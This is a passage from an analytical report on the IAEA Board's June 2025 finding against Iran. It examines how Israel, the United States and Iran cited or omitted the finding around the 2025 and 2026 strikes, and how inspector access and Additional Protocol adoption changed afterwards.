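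The Board said that the case raised questions for the Security Council, but put off deciding when to report it and what the report should contain. It told Iran to put things right by explaining the uranium particles at two sites, saying where the missing material and equipment had gone, and giving inspectors the documents and access they needed. It also called on Iran to resume giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, which Iran had agreed to do in 2003 but stopped in 2021. In paragraph 11, the Board stressed its support for a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran".

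The resolution's preamble repeats most of the findings against Iran in Grossi's report but leaves out the statement that there were no credible indications of a current programme. Grossi had also left that statement out of his 9 June speech to the Board.

Within hours of the vote, Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow, which bore out the Arms Control Association's warning. The Board had just rebuked Iran for withholding design information about new plants.

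### What Israel and the United States told the United Nations

Israel sent its explanation to the Security Council four days after it began bombing Iran. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) devotes one sentence to the Board's finding, in which Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar accurately wrote that Iran was in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, "as recently determined by the IAEA Board of Governors."

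Sa'ar's main argument went much further than the Board had. He wrote that "reliable intelligence" had confirmed in recent months that Iran had "significantly accelerated its clandestine efforts to develop nuclear weapons". He called the attack a last resort, prompted by an unspecified "critical development" in the weapons programme and by the threat of more attacks from Iran and its allies. Much of the letter concerns other matters, including Iran's ballistic missiles, its support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and its leaders' threats to destroy Israel.

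The sentence about the Board comes between the intelligence claim and a complaint that Iran had responded with "a further escalation" instead of complying. Iran did announce a new enrichment site. But the Board voted on 12 June and Israel attacked early the next morning, so Iran had less than a day to meet demands that would have taken any government weeks.

Israel made the case at greater length in September, in a working paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. The paper, *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), cites the June resolution twice and quotes the words about being unable to verify that there was no diversion. It gives the document number of the meeting's agenda instead of the resolution's. More seriously, the quotation appears under the heading "Iran's Nuclear Weapons Endeavour", just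 before Israel's own intelligence about work on bomb components, so a reader could easily think the Board had confirmed that intelligence. Israel never mentioned the inspectors' statement that they had no credible indications of a current programme.

The working paper makes specific allegations that Sa'ar's letter did not. Israel named SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation, and said that its experts were working on neutron sources, detonation systems and computer modelling. Israel supplied no documents. It also softened its June claim that Iran had accelerated "efforts to develop nuclear weapons", saying in September that Iran had accelerated "activities relevant for nuclear weapons development capabilities".

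The inspectors' evidence does not refute Israel's conclusion, because much of the alleged work needs no nuclear material, which is what IAEA inspectors are best at detecting. But American intelligence did not support the conclusion. According to Galbraith, American agencies thought at the start of 2025 that Iran could turn its stockpile into weapons-grade uranium within days. They also thought that Iran was at least a year from fitting a bomb to a missile and had not decided to build a bomb. Davenport reported that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had made that decision.

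Israel made more use of the IAEA's measurements than of the Board's finding, which concerned old material and poor cooperation. In the working paper, Israel cited the Agency's figures for Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which was recent, growing and undisputed. It combined them with its own intelligence to argue that Iran was reaching "a dangerous crossroad".

In the United States' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), by contrast, the diplomat Dorothy Shea reported the strikes under Article 51 as collective self-defence of Israel, without mentioning the IAEA, its report or the Board's resolution, which her government had helped to draft and pass two weeks before. She based her case instead on Iran's attacks on Americans and Israelis over more than four decades, its threats, its refusal to stop enriching uranium beyond the needs of civilian power, and the failure of the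 talks. An inspector's finding would have been most useful on the question of whether Iran's programme was peaceful, but there she wrote only that Iran's record of atrocities gave "no basis to believe" its claims.

Shea did not explain why she left out the inspectors. She may have been cautious, since anyone who cited the inspectors for the finding could expect to have "no credible indications" quoted in reply. Or her government may have seen no need to cite them. If Israel and Iran were already at war, as she argued, the lawfulness of the strikes did not depend on Iran's safeguards record. The American letter of March 2003 on the invasion of Iraq had also left out the inspectors.

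### Iran's answer, and Grossi's

Ambassador Amir Saeid Iravani replied to Shea three days later in Iran's *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025). He argued that Article 51 allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered one. He cited rulings of the International Court of Justice and Security Council resolution 487, which condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor. All three plants the United States bombed were under safeguards, and he asked what purpose safeguards served if unilateral force could "simply replace the protections offered by IAEA".

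Iravani put Iran's civilian dead at 935. Israel's working paper counts 31 people killed in Israel.

Like Shea, Iravani misrepresented the inspection record by leaving things out. He wrote that Grossi's report "does not substantiate any breach by Iran of its safeguards obligations", although it did so at several sites. He also wrote that the Agency had "unequivocally" confirmed that there was no evidence of a weapons programme, when the Agency had made only a guarded statement about indications. Neither government mentioned the Board's resolution of 12 June in arguing about the American strikes.

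Iran's foreign ministry said Grossi's report had contributed to the Israeli attack, an accusation Iravani had not made. According to Dawn, ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei told Grossi on X that the Western governments had used his "absolutely biased report" to draft the resolution, and that Israel had then used the resolution "as a final pretext". The ministry extended the accusation to the American strikes, according to Iran International's *IAEA report enabled attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, foreign ministry says* (2025). That claim is hard to support because the American letter did not cite the report.

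Baghaei was responding to a television interview on 17 June, in which Grossi told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2025) that the Agency "did not have any proof" of a systematic effort to move to a nuclear weapon. Grossi added that this did not mean everything was in order. He said the material for a bomb was there, but a bomb needs other parts. He described himself as an auditor and said he would only be speculating about how long Iran would take to make those parts.

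Baghaei wrote, "This is too late," and accused Grossi of having obscured the truth. The accusation does not fit the report, because Iran had quoted its sentence about "no credible indications" on 3 June, nine days before the vote. It fits Grossi's speech of 9 June better, because he summarised the report for the governments about to vote on it and gave them the conclusions that counted against Iran but left out the main one in its favour.

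On 19 June Grossi went further, telling CNN that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action", according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*. According to Ynet News, he added that governments decide on force for political reasons, which have "nothing to do with what we say". He was right that the report gave little basis for an attack, since nothing in it suggested that Iran was about to attack anyone. But his view of how governments behave was too hopeful, since Sa'ar had cited the Board's finding two days earlier in a letter defending the war.

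### Whether the vote caused the attack or set its date

Israel had wanted to attack Iran's nuclear programme long before June. For years it had covertly attacked Iranian nuclear plants and scientists, and it had opposed the 2015 deal from the start. Galbraith writes that the strikes were "apparently long in the making" and that Israel had delayed them because of the American talks and in the hope of American support. She cites an April 2025 *New York Times* article reporting that Trump had rejected an Israeli plan to strike.

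The operation was also too large to have been prepared overnight. By Israel's count, it killed about 30 Iranian commanders and 11 nuclear scientists and hit eight nuclear facilities and more than 720 military sites in twelve days. The United States was expecting trouble too. Reuters reported on the day of the vote that Washington was already pulling staff out of the Middle East.

Israel's choice of targets also shows that the attack was not a response to the particular violations that the Board had found. Those violations concerned Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad. None of these is on the partial list of bombed nuclear sites in Israel's working paper, which includes the enrichment plants, the Arak reactor and four sites that Israel connected with weapons research. Iran had emptied or demolished most of the places that the IAEA investigated years earlier, so there may have been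 little left to bomb.

The vote could still have determined the date of the strikes, but so could any of several other events that week.

Trump had given the talks 60 days, and according to Iran International that period ended on 12 June, the day of the Board's vote. If Israel had been holding back for the sake of American diplomacy, as Galbraith says, the end of the deadline removed its reason to wait, which would explain the timing of the strikes even without the Board's resolution.

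The negotiators still planned to meet for a sixth round on 15 June, and Iravani called the attack a deliberate attempt to sabotage diplomacy. Israel had reason to strike before the 15th if it feared a deal, but if it expected the talks to fail, waiting three more days would have given it a better claim to have exhausted diplomacy. Galbraith's account suggests that the talks were more likely to fail than succeed, because five earlier rounds had not produced an agreement and Iran was refusing to give up enrichment.

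Alvira, the former IAEA fellow, has mentioned reports that Israel timed the attack to the resolution. Israel could easily have done so, because a June vote was likely once the Board had asked in November for a report by spring. A government planning an attack for that month would have welcomed a formal finding the day before. But Israel never said, in either the June letter or the September paper, that it had waited for the Board. In 1998, by contrast, the American defence secretary said openly that the attack would wait for Butler's report. The main evidence that Israel timed the 2025 attack to the resolution is the one-day gap between them, which the expiry of Trump's deadline explains equally well.

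If the resolution had failed, Israel's letter would have lacked one sentence and its working paper one quotation. Israel would still have had its intelligence, the IAEA's stockpile figures, the missile attacks of 2024 and an operation ready to launch. The finding was a small part of the justification for the attack and may have helped to fix its date, but it is very unlikely to have caused the attack.

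The case is weaker still for the American strikes. After 13 June, Trump wavered in public for more than a week. On 19 June his press secretary read out his statement, broadcast on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2025), that he would decide "within the next two weeks" because there was a substantial chance of negotiations. The United States bombed Iran three days later. The reasons officials and commentators discussed in between were the prospects for a deal and the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies so deep underground that only American bombs had much chance of reaching it. Davenport suspects that Netanyahu meant to draw the United States in when he promised to "eliminate" a programme that his own air force could not destroy. Trump's decision depended on the war Israel had started, and the Board's vote played no visible part in that decision.

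The Iranian accusation fits this evidence better than it may seem to. Baghaei called the resolution a pretext, and Iravani called the attack premeditated. If Israel had planned the attack in advance, the resolution cannot have caused it but could still have given Israel an excuse. The Arms Control Association had feared that a censure would provoke Iran and lead to a wider conflict. That sequence had begun only a few hours before the bombing started.

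### How lawyers judged the claim of self-defence

Most of the legal argument was about whether Israel could defend itself against an attack that had not happened. The American case depended on the answer, because a state can join in collective self-defence only if the country it is helping has the right to defend itself.

Galbraith identifies two possible justifications for Israel's attack. The first is that it forestalled an imminent Iranian attack. This requires reading the UN Charter to allow a state to act before it is attacked, and then proof that an attack was imminent. Israel made a similar argument for bombing Osirak in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned that bombing as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The second is that Israel and Iran were already at war, as Israel and the United States both said in their letters, and that the attack was part of that war. Galbraith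 finds this doubtful too. Iran had last struck Israel directly in October 2024, and the size of Israel's operation eight months later raised serious questions about whether it was necessary and proportionate.

Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, was more definite and called both countries' strikes manifest violations of the Charter. She relied on the law professor Adil Haque, who found no Iranian attack under way, imminent or even impending on 12 June. Threats to destroy Israel, however vile, did not count as such an attack. She also noted that Sa'ar's letter never mentions Article 51, and that Israel sent it four days into the operation instead of immediately.

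Even Michael Schmitt, who recognised an existing conflict between Israel and Iran, did not think that it settled whether Israel's attack was justified. Xu quotes him as saying that one must reassess the justification for force when the nature of a conflict changes significantly, as it did when Israel attacked nuclear sites after "a relative lull in the fighting".

The American claim also depended on whether Israel had started the war lawfully. By 22 June Iranian missiles had killed people in Israeli cities, so the United States could say it was defending a country under attack. But if Israel had started the war unlawfully, Iran was entitled to defend itself, and the United States, as Israel's ally, could not treat Iran's response as the original wrong. Xu allows that missiles aimed at civilians would be unlawful whoever had started the war. She thinks this might justify shooting them down,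 but not bombing enrichment plants.

When the Security Council met on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, according to Galbraith, while Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were legal. Sierra Leone's delegate said that the Council had not authorised the strikes and that there had been no "clear invocation of the right of self-defence in response to an imminent attack", the United Nations reported. On 23 June President Macron of France said that "there is no legality" in the strikes, though he shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb. France had helped to submit the resolution of 12 June, but Macron evidently did not regard it as permission to attack.

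The lawyers also gave the finding little weight. Galbraith mentions it as background, introducing it with the word "separately", and Xu does not use it in her analysis of self-defence. This is unsurprising, because refusing to explain uranium particles from the early 2000s violates a safeguards agreement but is not an armed attack, and it does not indicate when one might come.

If the finding bears on whether force was necessary, it counts against the attackers. Israel called its attack a last resort, and the United States said peaceful measures were exhausted. Yet on 12 June the Board had given Iran a list of steps to take, endorsed its talks with the United States and left open a referral to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany could also still restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and they began to do so on 28 August, nine weeks after Israel and the United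 States stopped bombing.

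## Iran since the strikes: inspectors shut out of the bombed sites

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Israel and the United States damaged eight of them in the twelve-day war, and in late 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the eight. They had never seen a ninth, a new enrichment plant that Iran says was also attacked. They got into 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities by February 2026, when a second war began. Since then they have visited only the Bushehr power station, which counts as three facilities.

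| Period | Undamaged facilities visited (of 13) | Bombed facilities visited (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to 3 September 2025 | Bushehr only | 0 |
| 4 September to 12 November 2025 | 7, including Bushehr | 0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 5 more | 0 |
| 28 February to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr only | 0 |

### What inspectors could see before the war

The Agency carried out 493 inspections in 2024, more than nine a week. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the Agency, puts the usual inspection effort at more than 1,000 person-days a year. Rauf adds that before the strikes, inspectors had verified 125 full-size cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, containing more than 20,000 centrifuges in total.

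Inspectors saw much less outside the declared plants. In February 2021, nearly three years after President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, which it had applied provisionally since 2016. Since then, according to the IAEA, inspectors have not visited any location in Iran under the protocol or entered the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. By June 2025 they could count the centrifuges Iran had installed but not those in storage.

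Iran had also retaliated against Board votes before the strikes. It began applying the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and stopped in February 2006, the month the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Rauf writes that Iran responded to a critical resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025 Iran answered the finding of non-compliance by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency asked to inspect the plant immediately, Iran agreed, and the inspectors planned to go on 13 June. The bombing started that day, and the Agency cancelled the visit. This is the best available evidence of how the finding would have affected access if no attack had followed. Iran expanded its programme in defiance of the Board but was still willing to admit inspectors, though it might have changed its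 mind within a week.

### The law of July 2025

Inspectors were in Iran when the attack began, and moved to a UN compound in Tehran. The IAEA stopped all inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. An anonymous Tehran-based analyst, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says that Iran expelled them on 4 July. The IAEA describes the withdrawal as its own decision, as does Iran's ambassador to the Agency in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). The bombing therefore caused the first loss of access, before Iran had refused anything.

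On 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Any inspection would now need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, according to Reuters' *Iran cuts off IAEA access under new law* (2025). The Stimson analyst describes bans on new cameras, inspectors' access and reporting that would last until Iran's nuclear sites were physically secure, other governments respected its claim to a right to enrich uranium, and what Iran saw as politically motivated resolutions stopped. Rauf, drawing on press reports, lists the conditions as a guarantee against further attack, continued enrichment and no return of UN sanctions. Iran had wanted most of these things for years, so the law was partly a bargaining position.

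In practice the law worked as a permit system. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the council would consider requests one at a time. On 27 August inspectors returned to Bushehr to check the reactor's refuelling. Rauf says Russia had insisted on the visit because its nuclear agreement with Iran required it.

For the other sites, Iran proposed on 14 August that the Agency apply case by case to visit undamaged plants. Iran would report on the damaged ones within a month of a deal, and the two sides would then negotiate the next steps. Grossi replied that nobody could suspend the safeguards agreement, and asked for reports on the enriched uranium. The Agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so its check of Iran's stock was already overdue.

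Iran also withdrew its acceptance of two inspectors that day. On 14 May, a month before the war, they had inspected the enrichment plant at Fordow and taken some pages of its design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret for the oversight. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior, but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and called Iran's decision unjustified. American bombers attacked Fordow on 22 June. Nothing connects the pages with the attack, and foreign governments had been studying the plant for years. But Iran already suspected inspectors of helping its enemies, and it could now cite a documented lapse.

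### The Cairo arrangement and the November vote

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. The Agency would give the usual notice before visiting undamaged plants. Iran would report on the bombed plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time". Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that the deal had no timetable and attributed this to Iran's loss of trust in the Agency.

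Over the next two days the Agency gave notice of 11 inspections in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran allowed only one, at the Tehran research reactor. On 28 September the old UN sanctions came back into force. Iran had threatened to suspend cooperation if this happened, and Rauf wrote that it had done so everywhere except at Bushehr and the Tehran reactor. But in October and early November inspectors also got into three other facilities in Tehran, and a team was on its way to Isfahan, with Iran's agreement, when the Agency reported on 12 November. Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, or about one a week, down from nine. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because the bombing had left no enrichment plant known to be working.

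The return of sanctions also made inspections riskier for Iran. Unlike its safeguards agreement, the restored Security Council resolutions forbid Iran to enrich at all. If an inspector found even one working centrifuge at a bombed plant, they would now be reporting a violation. Iran considers the resolutions void, but it could expect the Board to disagree.

On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the Board passed a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The vote was 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In the text the IAEA published, the Board told Iran to account for its uranium "without delay" and asked Grossi to report on whether Iran was obeying the restored UN resolutions. The Board did not mention the attacks on Iran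 there.

Iran declared the Cairo arrangement terminated the same day, and Araghchi blamed the resolution. Davenport notes that Iran had already publicly called the arrangement void, and writes that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. The second claim is too harsh about the undamaged plants, where the Agency said Iran had "begun to facilitate" inspections, but it is right about the bombed ones. Ten weeks after Cairo, Iran had not sent the report it had promised.

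Najafi had warned that the vote would damage cooperation. Iran had cancelled the arrangement but kept carrying out the part it had already begun. By the end of January it had admitted inspectors to four of the six undamaged facilities they had not yet visited, and in February it let them into a fifth, a waste store at Karaj. The sixth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material.

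Iran would not discuss the bombed plants. On 2 February 2026 it wrote that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on the end of "perceived threats".

Three days later the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to inspect the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran replied only that both had been attacked. On 18 February the IAEA repeated an offer to examine the new plant's design information in an office in Tehran, so that work could begin without anyone entering a damaged site. It reported on 27 February that it still did not know exactly where the plant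 was.

### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, as they had in 2025. American and Iranian delegations had held indirect talks in Geneva two days earlier, with Grossi present as an adviser, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. The attack came one day after an IAEA report critical of Iran, just as the 2025 attack had come one day after the Board's vote that June. But the Board had not yet met to consider the 2026 report, which is a reason to be cautious about reading much into the one-day gap in 2025.

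The Agency stopped inspections again. Satellite images later showed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Iran also reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, and the Agency identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Since the first war, Iran had opened Bushehr to inspectors earlier and more consistently than any other site, but this did not protect it from attack.

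Because of this war, inspectors lost the access they had regained over the winter. In February 2026 they could still report that nobody was reprocessing nuclear fuel to extract plutonium at two facilities in Tehran as of late December. By June they could no longer confirm this, and they had received no information about any facility except Bushehr, which they inspected on 1–3 June.

The most serious gap in the Agency's knowledge concerned the enriched uranium. The Agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. After that date the Agency could give no information on the amount, form or location of the stock. Rauf calculates that the 60 percent material would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. Trucks could move them easily. Reuters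 cited an Iranian source as saying that most of the material had left Fordow before the American attack, but Trump insisted that nothing had been taken out.

### Resolutions and letters, June to December 2026

On 10 June the Board voted by 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to demand that Iran provide complete information on its nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. In the resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in twelve months to remedy its non-compliance, and again did not mention the attacks. Iran called the resolution "whitewashing military aggression", according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*.

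The United States and Iran also agreed on a memorandum of understanding that month, but soon disputed what it meant for inspections. Grossi said it required Iran to admit inspectors, while Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In practice, the sites stayed closed because Iran controlled them.

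In August Iran demanded a protocol on inspecting sites that had been attacked. It had argued since 2025 that its safeguards agreement contains no provisions for wartime. The argument has some merit, since nobody had bombed working, safeguarded plants full of nuclear material on this scale before, and inspectors need to agree on routes, protective equipment and how to deal with unexploded bombs. But the Agency had been offering to discuss these matters for a year, and the demand gave Iran another reason to wait.

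On 9 September, the day the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran called the expectation of routine inspections "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Inspectors were still at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

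By November the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had been due to visit 17 months earlier. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that diplomats believed the plant was in the bombed tunnels, but that a senior diplomat said its location was unknown. The Agency asked Iran to consider gradual steps. On 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported Najafi's reply that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim.

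On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said Iranian experts would be able to rebuild the damaged installations.

### Iran's reasons

When the suspension law took effect, Iran was prominently accusing the Agency of giving Israel a pretext for its strikes through the June finding. The complaint then faded from Iran's formal case. In his long speech of November 2025, Najafi mostly attacks the Western governments and never says that the finding led to the war. The February 2026 letters that the Agency quotes rely on threats and practical obstacles. Iranian diplomats may have preferred an argument that the Agency could answer with practical concessions, but the change makes it harder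 to treat that complaint as the main reason for keeping inspectors out.

Iran also complains that the Agency did not condemn the attacks. On the first day of the war, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions in which IAEA members called armed attacks on peaceful facilities a violation of the UN Charter. He came close to condemning the attacks, but he only stated the principle and did not accuse Israel of breaking it. According to Chatham House, Iranian diplomats contrast this with the Agency's language about Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants, while the Agency says it condemned both equally.

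The complaint is fairer when aimed at the Board, which twice censured Iran over what inspectors could not see and neither time mentioned the bombing that had driven them out. Condemning the bombing would not have made the sites safer to enter, but it would have been a sign to Iran that cooperating with the Agency brought some protection.

Iran might also fear that declaring the surviving uranium would mark it for bombing. This is the most plausible of its possible motives, though Iran has stated it the least directly. In February 2026 it wrote that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations". In the autumn it complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, the Associated Press reported, and stressed that the Agency's work must stay confidential. Such a fear would be reasonable, because the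 report Iran owes the Agency must include the uranium's location, and President Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again.

But the same silence would suit a government that was keeping the uranium for a bomb, and outsiders cannot tell whether Iran is hiding it from bombers or from inspectors. The Stimson analyst thinks Iran wants to be seen as able to build a weapon so that it can deter further attacks without building one. If so, uncertainty about the stock is useful to Iran whether or not the Agency keeps secrets.

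The danger at the damaged sites was a good reason for delay in 2025. Rauf lists unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds among the hazards, and expects some of the material may be scattered in the rubble. Najafi said in November 2025 that it was "neither safe nor feasible" to send even Iranian staff there. By February 2026, however, satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow as well as the traffic at Isfahan. People were evidently working there, although the Agency could not tell what the activity was for.

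### The case against Iran

In a June 2026 statement published by the UK government, Britain, France, Germany and the United States said Iran's cooperation fell far short of its duties "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces". They added that Iran had not engaged with the Agency at all on the questions left over from before the war.

The Agency's reports support them on this. In each one from September 2025 to June 2026, the Agency recorded that Iran had not discussed the undeclared uranium and equipment of the early 2000s. Iran had been giving the Agency unsatisfactory answers since 2019, so it may well be using the war as an excuse to avoid these questions. Bomb damage cannot explain its silence, because the places concerned were not among the damaged plants. Iran could also describe what became of a laboratory experiment in the 1990s without telling an enemy where its enriched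 uranium is now, so fear of revealing targets cannot easily explain the silence either.

Iran's legal duties also continue. It remains a party to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections by passing a law. The agreement requires a special report "without delay" when an unusual event may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and a bombing is clearly such an event. The Agency has accepted that security concerns may affect how inspectors reach a site, but those concerns don't release Iran from its duty to tell the Agency what nuclear material it has.

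Najafi's account of Iran's cooperation was also inaccurate. He told the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had been given access to every undamaged facility, and cited Grossi's report as proof. The report recorded visits to seven of the 13 undamaged facilities, and several refusals.

### How much of the loss comes from the use of the finding

The cuts Iran made in February 2021 were unrelated to the war, but they made the later losses worse. The Agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has left, partly because it did not know how many Iran had made.

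The bombing accounts for most of the access inspectors have lost in Iran since June 2025. They left the country because of it, and the following winter Iran, with few exceptions, admitted them to the undamaged plants but not the bombed ones. Access to the undamaged plants grew over the winter despite the return of sanctions and a hostile resolution, then collapsed when the second war began. If Iran had objected mainly to the Board's verdicts, it would have had little reason to treat the two groups of plants differently, although the bombed plants were also where inspectors were most likely to find something damaging to Iran.

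Debris and safety became less convincing reasons after the first few months, so fear of another attack must explain much of Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. This is a chill in the sense used here, but Iran seems to fear that inspectors' information will reach people choosing targets, and it would have that fear even if the Board had never voted. Iran also wants to trade access for sanctions relief and the right to enrich, and no one can confidently separate that motive from the fear using Iran's statements.

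The use of the June finding to justify the attack probably explains little of the inspectors' loss of access. If Israel had attacked without that finding, Iran would still have had damaged plants, a stock of uranium to protect and an enemy likely to return, and it is hard to imagine Iran telling inspectors where the uranium was. The finding may have made the suspension law harsher and easier to pass. That effect has lasted, because even visits to Bushehr now need permission from Iran's security council under a law that only parliament can repeal.

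## What other governments did after 2003 and after 2025

Iraq and Iran both kept inspectors out after an attack, but few governments are ever in that position. A wider deterrent effect would also make governments that were not attacked less willing to admit inspectors. After the invasion of Iraq, North Korea said openly that the war had made it less willing, but Libya and Iran accepted wider inspection within a year. After the strikes on Iran, several governments condemned attacks on inspected sites, but the IAEA's figures so far show no fall in the number of states that accept wider inspection.

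### North Korea, Libya and Iran in 2003

On 6 April 2003, three days before Baghdad fell, North Korea's foreign ministry said the war had shown that letting inspectors disarm a country "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". According to the Mail & Guardian's *North Korea to put faith in deterrence* (2003), the ministry added that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent an attack, and that even a non-aggression treaty with the United States, until then its main demand, would not. A commentator in the ruling party's newspaper had already written that North Korea would have shared Iraq's "miserable fate" if it had accepted inspection and disarmament, Dawn reported.

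No government has been clearer in citing an attack on another country as a reason to refuse inspectors. But North Korea was refusing them already. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, more than two months before the invasion. (Governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties.)

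Fear of the United States may still have influenced those decisions, because President Bush had grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil" in January 2002. *North Korea Ups the Ante in Nuclear Standoff* (Kerr, 2003) describes a statement of 12 May 2003 in which North Korea cited that phrase, the American policy of pre-emption and the attack on Iraq as evidence that it was in danger. North Korea also called its 1992 agreement with South Korea to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons a "dead document". The agreement provided for inspections, but the two countries had never carried them out.

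North Korea did not act as if it fully believed its statement of 6 April. Later that month it offered to give up its nuclear programmes in return for concessions. According to a South Korean ambassador whom Kerr cites, these included an "assurance of non-aggression", which North Korea had just called useless. In July 2007, nine months after its first nuclear test, it let IAEA inspectors back into its main nuclear complex as part of a deal that included fuel aid, and it expelled them again in 2009. The invasion of Iraq probably hardened North Korea's position and certainly gave it a better argument, but North Korea had already chosen its course and could still bargain over inspection afterwards.

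Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, by contrast, announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in March 2004 it signed an Additional Protocol. The Bush administration gave the invasion of Iraq much of the credit. The timing is consistent with this, since Libyan envoys had approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion began.

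Sceptics reply that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in secret talks with the Clinton administration in 1999 and badly wanted an end to American sanctions. In October 2003 Western governments also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme much harder to deny. Fear of an invasion may have hastened a bargain that Gaddafi already wanted. He got sanctions relief, but in 2011 NATO bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. No inspection finding played a part in that attack. North Korea's foreign ministry nonetheless said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

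Iran signed its Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, the day before Libya's announcement. By then American troops were in Iraq and Afghanistan, on either side of Iran. But Iran was also under pressure from the inspections. An Iranian opposition group had exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Board of Governors had given Iran until the end of October 2003 to answer the Agency's questions. Britain, France and Germany were offering a way to keep the case out of the Security Council. The invasion of Iraq may have made that offer more attractive, but Iran had good reason to accept it anyway.

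Iran never ratified the protocol, and twice stopped applying it after relations with Western governments worsened. It seems to have treated wider inspection as something to exchange for better treatment. Iran's decision in 2003 and Libya's are hard to reconcile with a simple theory that attacks deter states from accepting inspections, because an attack on a neighbour may make a government more willing to admit inspectors if it is also offered a deal.

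### Counting Additional Protocols

The reactions of three governments can't show how the rest reacted. The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force is a rough measure, because no state has to accept one. This table gives that number at the end of each year, though the last figure is not a year-end count.

| Year | In force | Year | In force | Year | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
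| 2002 | 28 | 2010 | 104 | 2018 | 134 |
| 2003 | 38 | 2011 | 114 | 2019 | 136 |
| 2004 | 62 | 2012 | 119 | 2020 | 136 |
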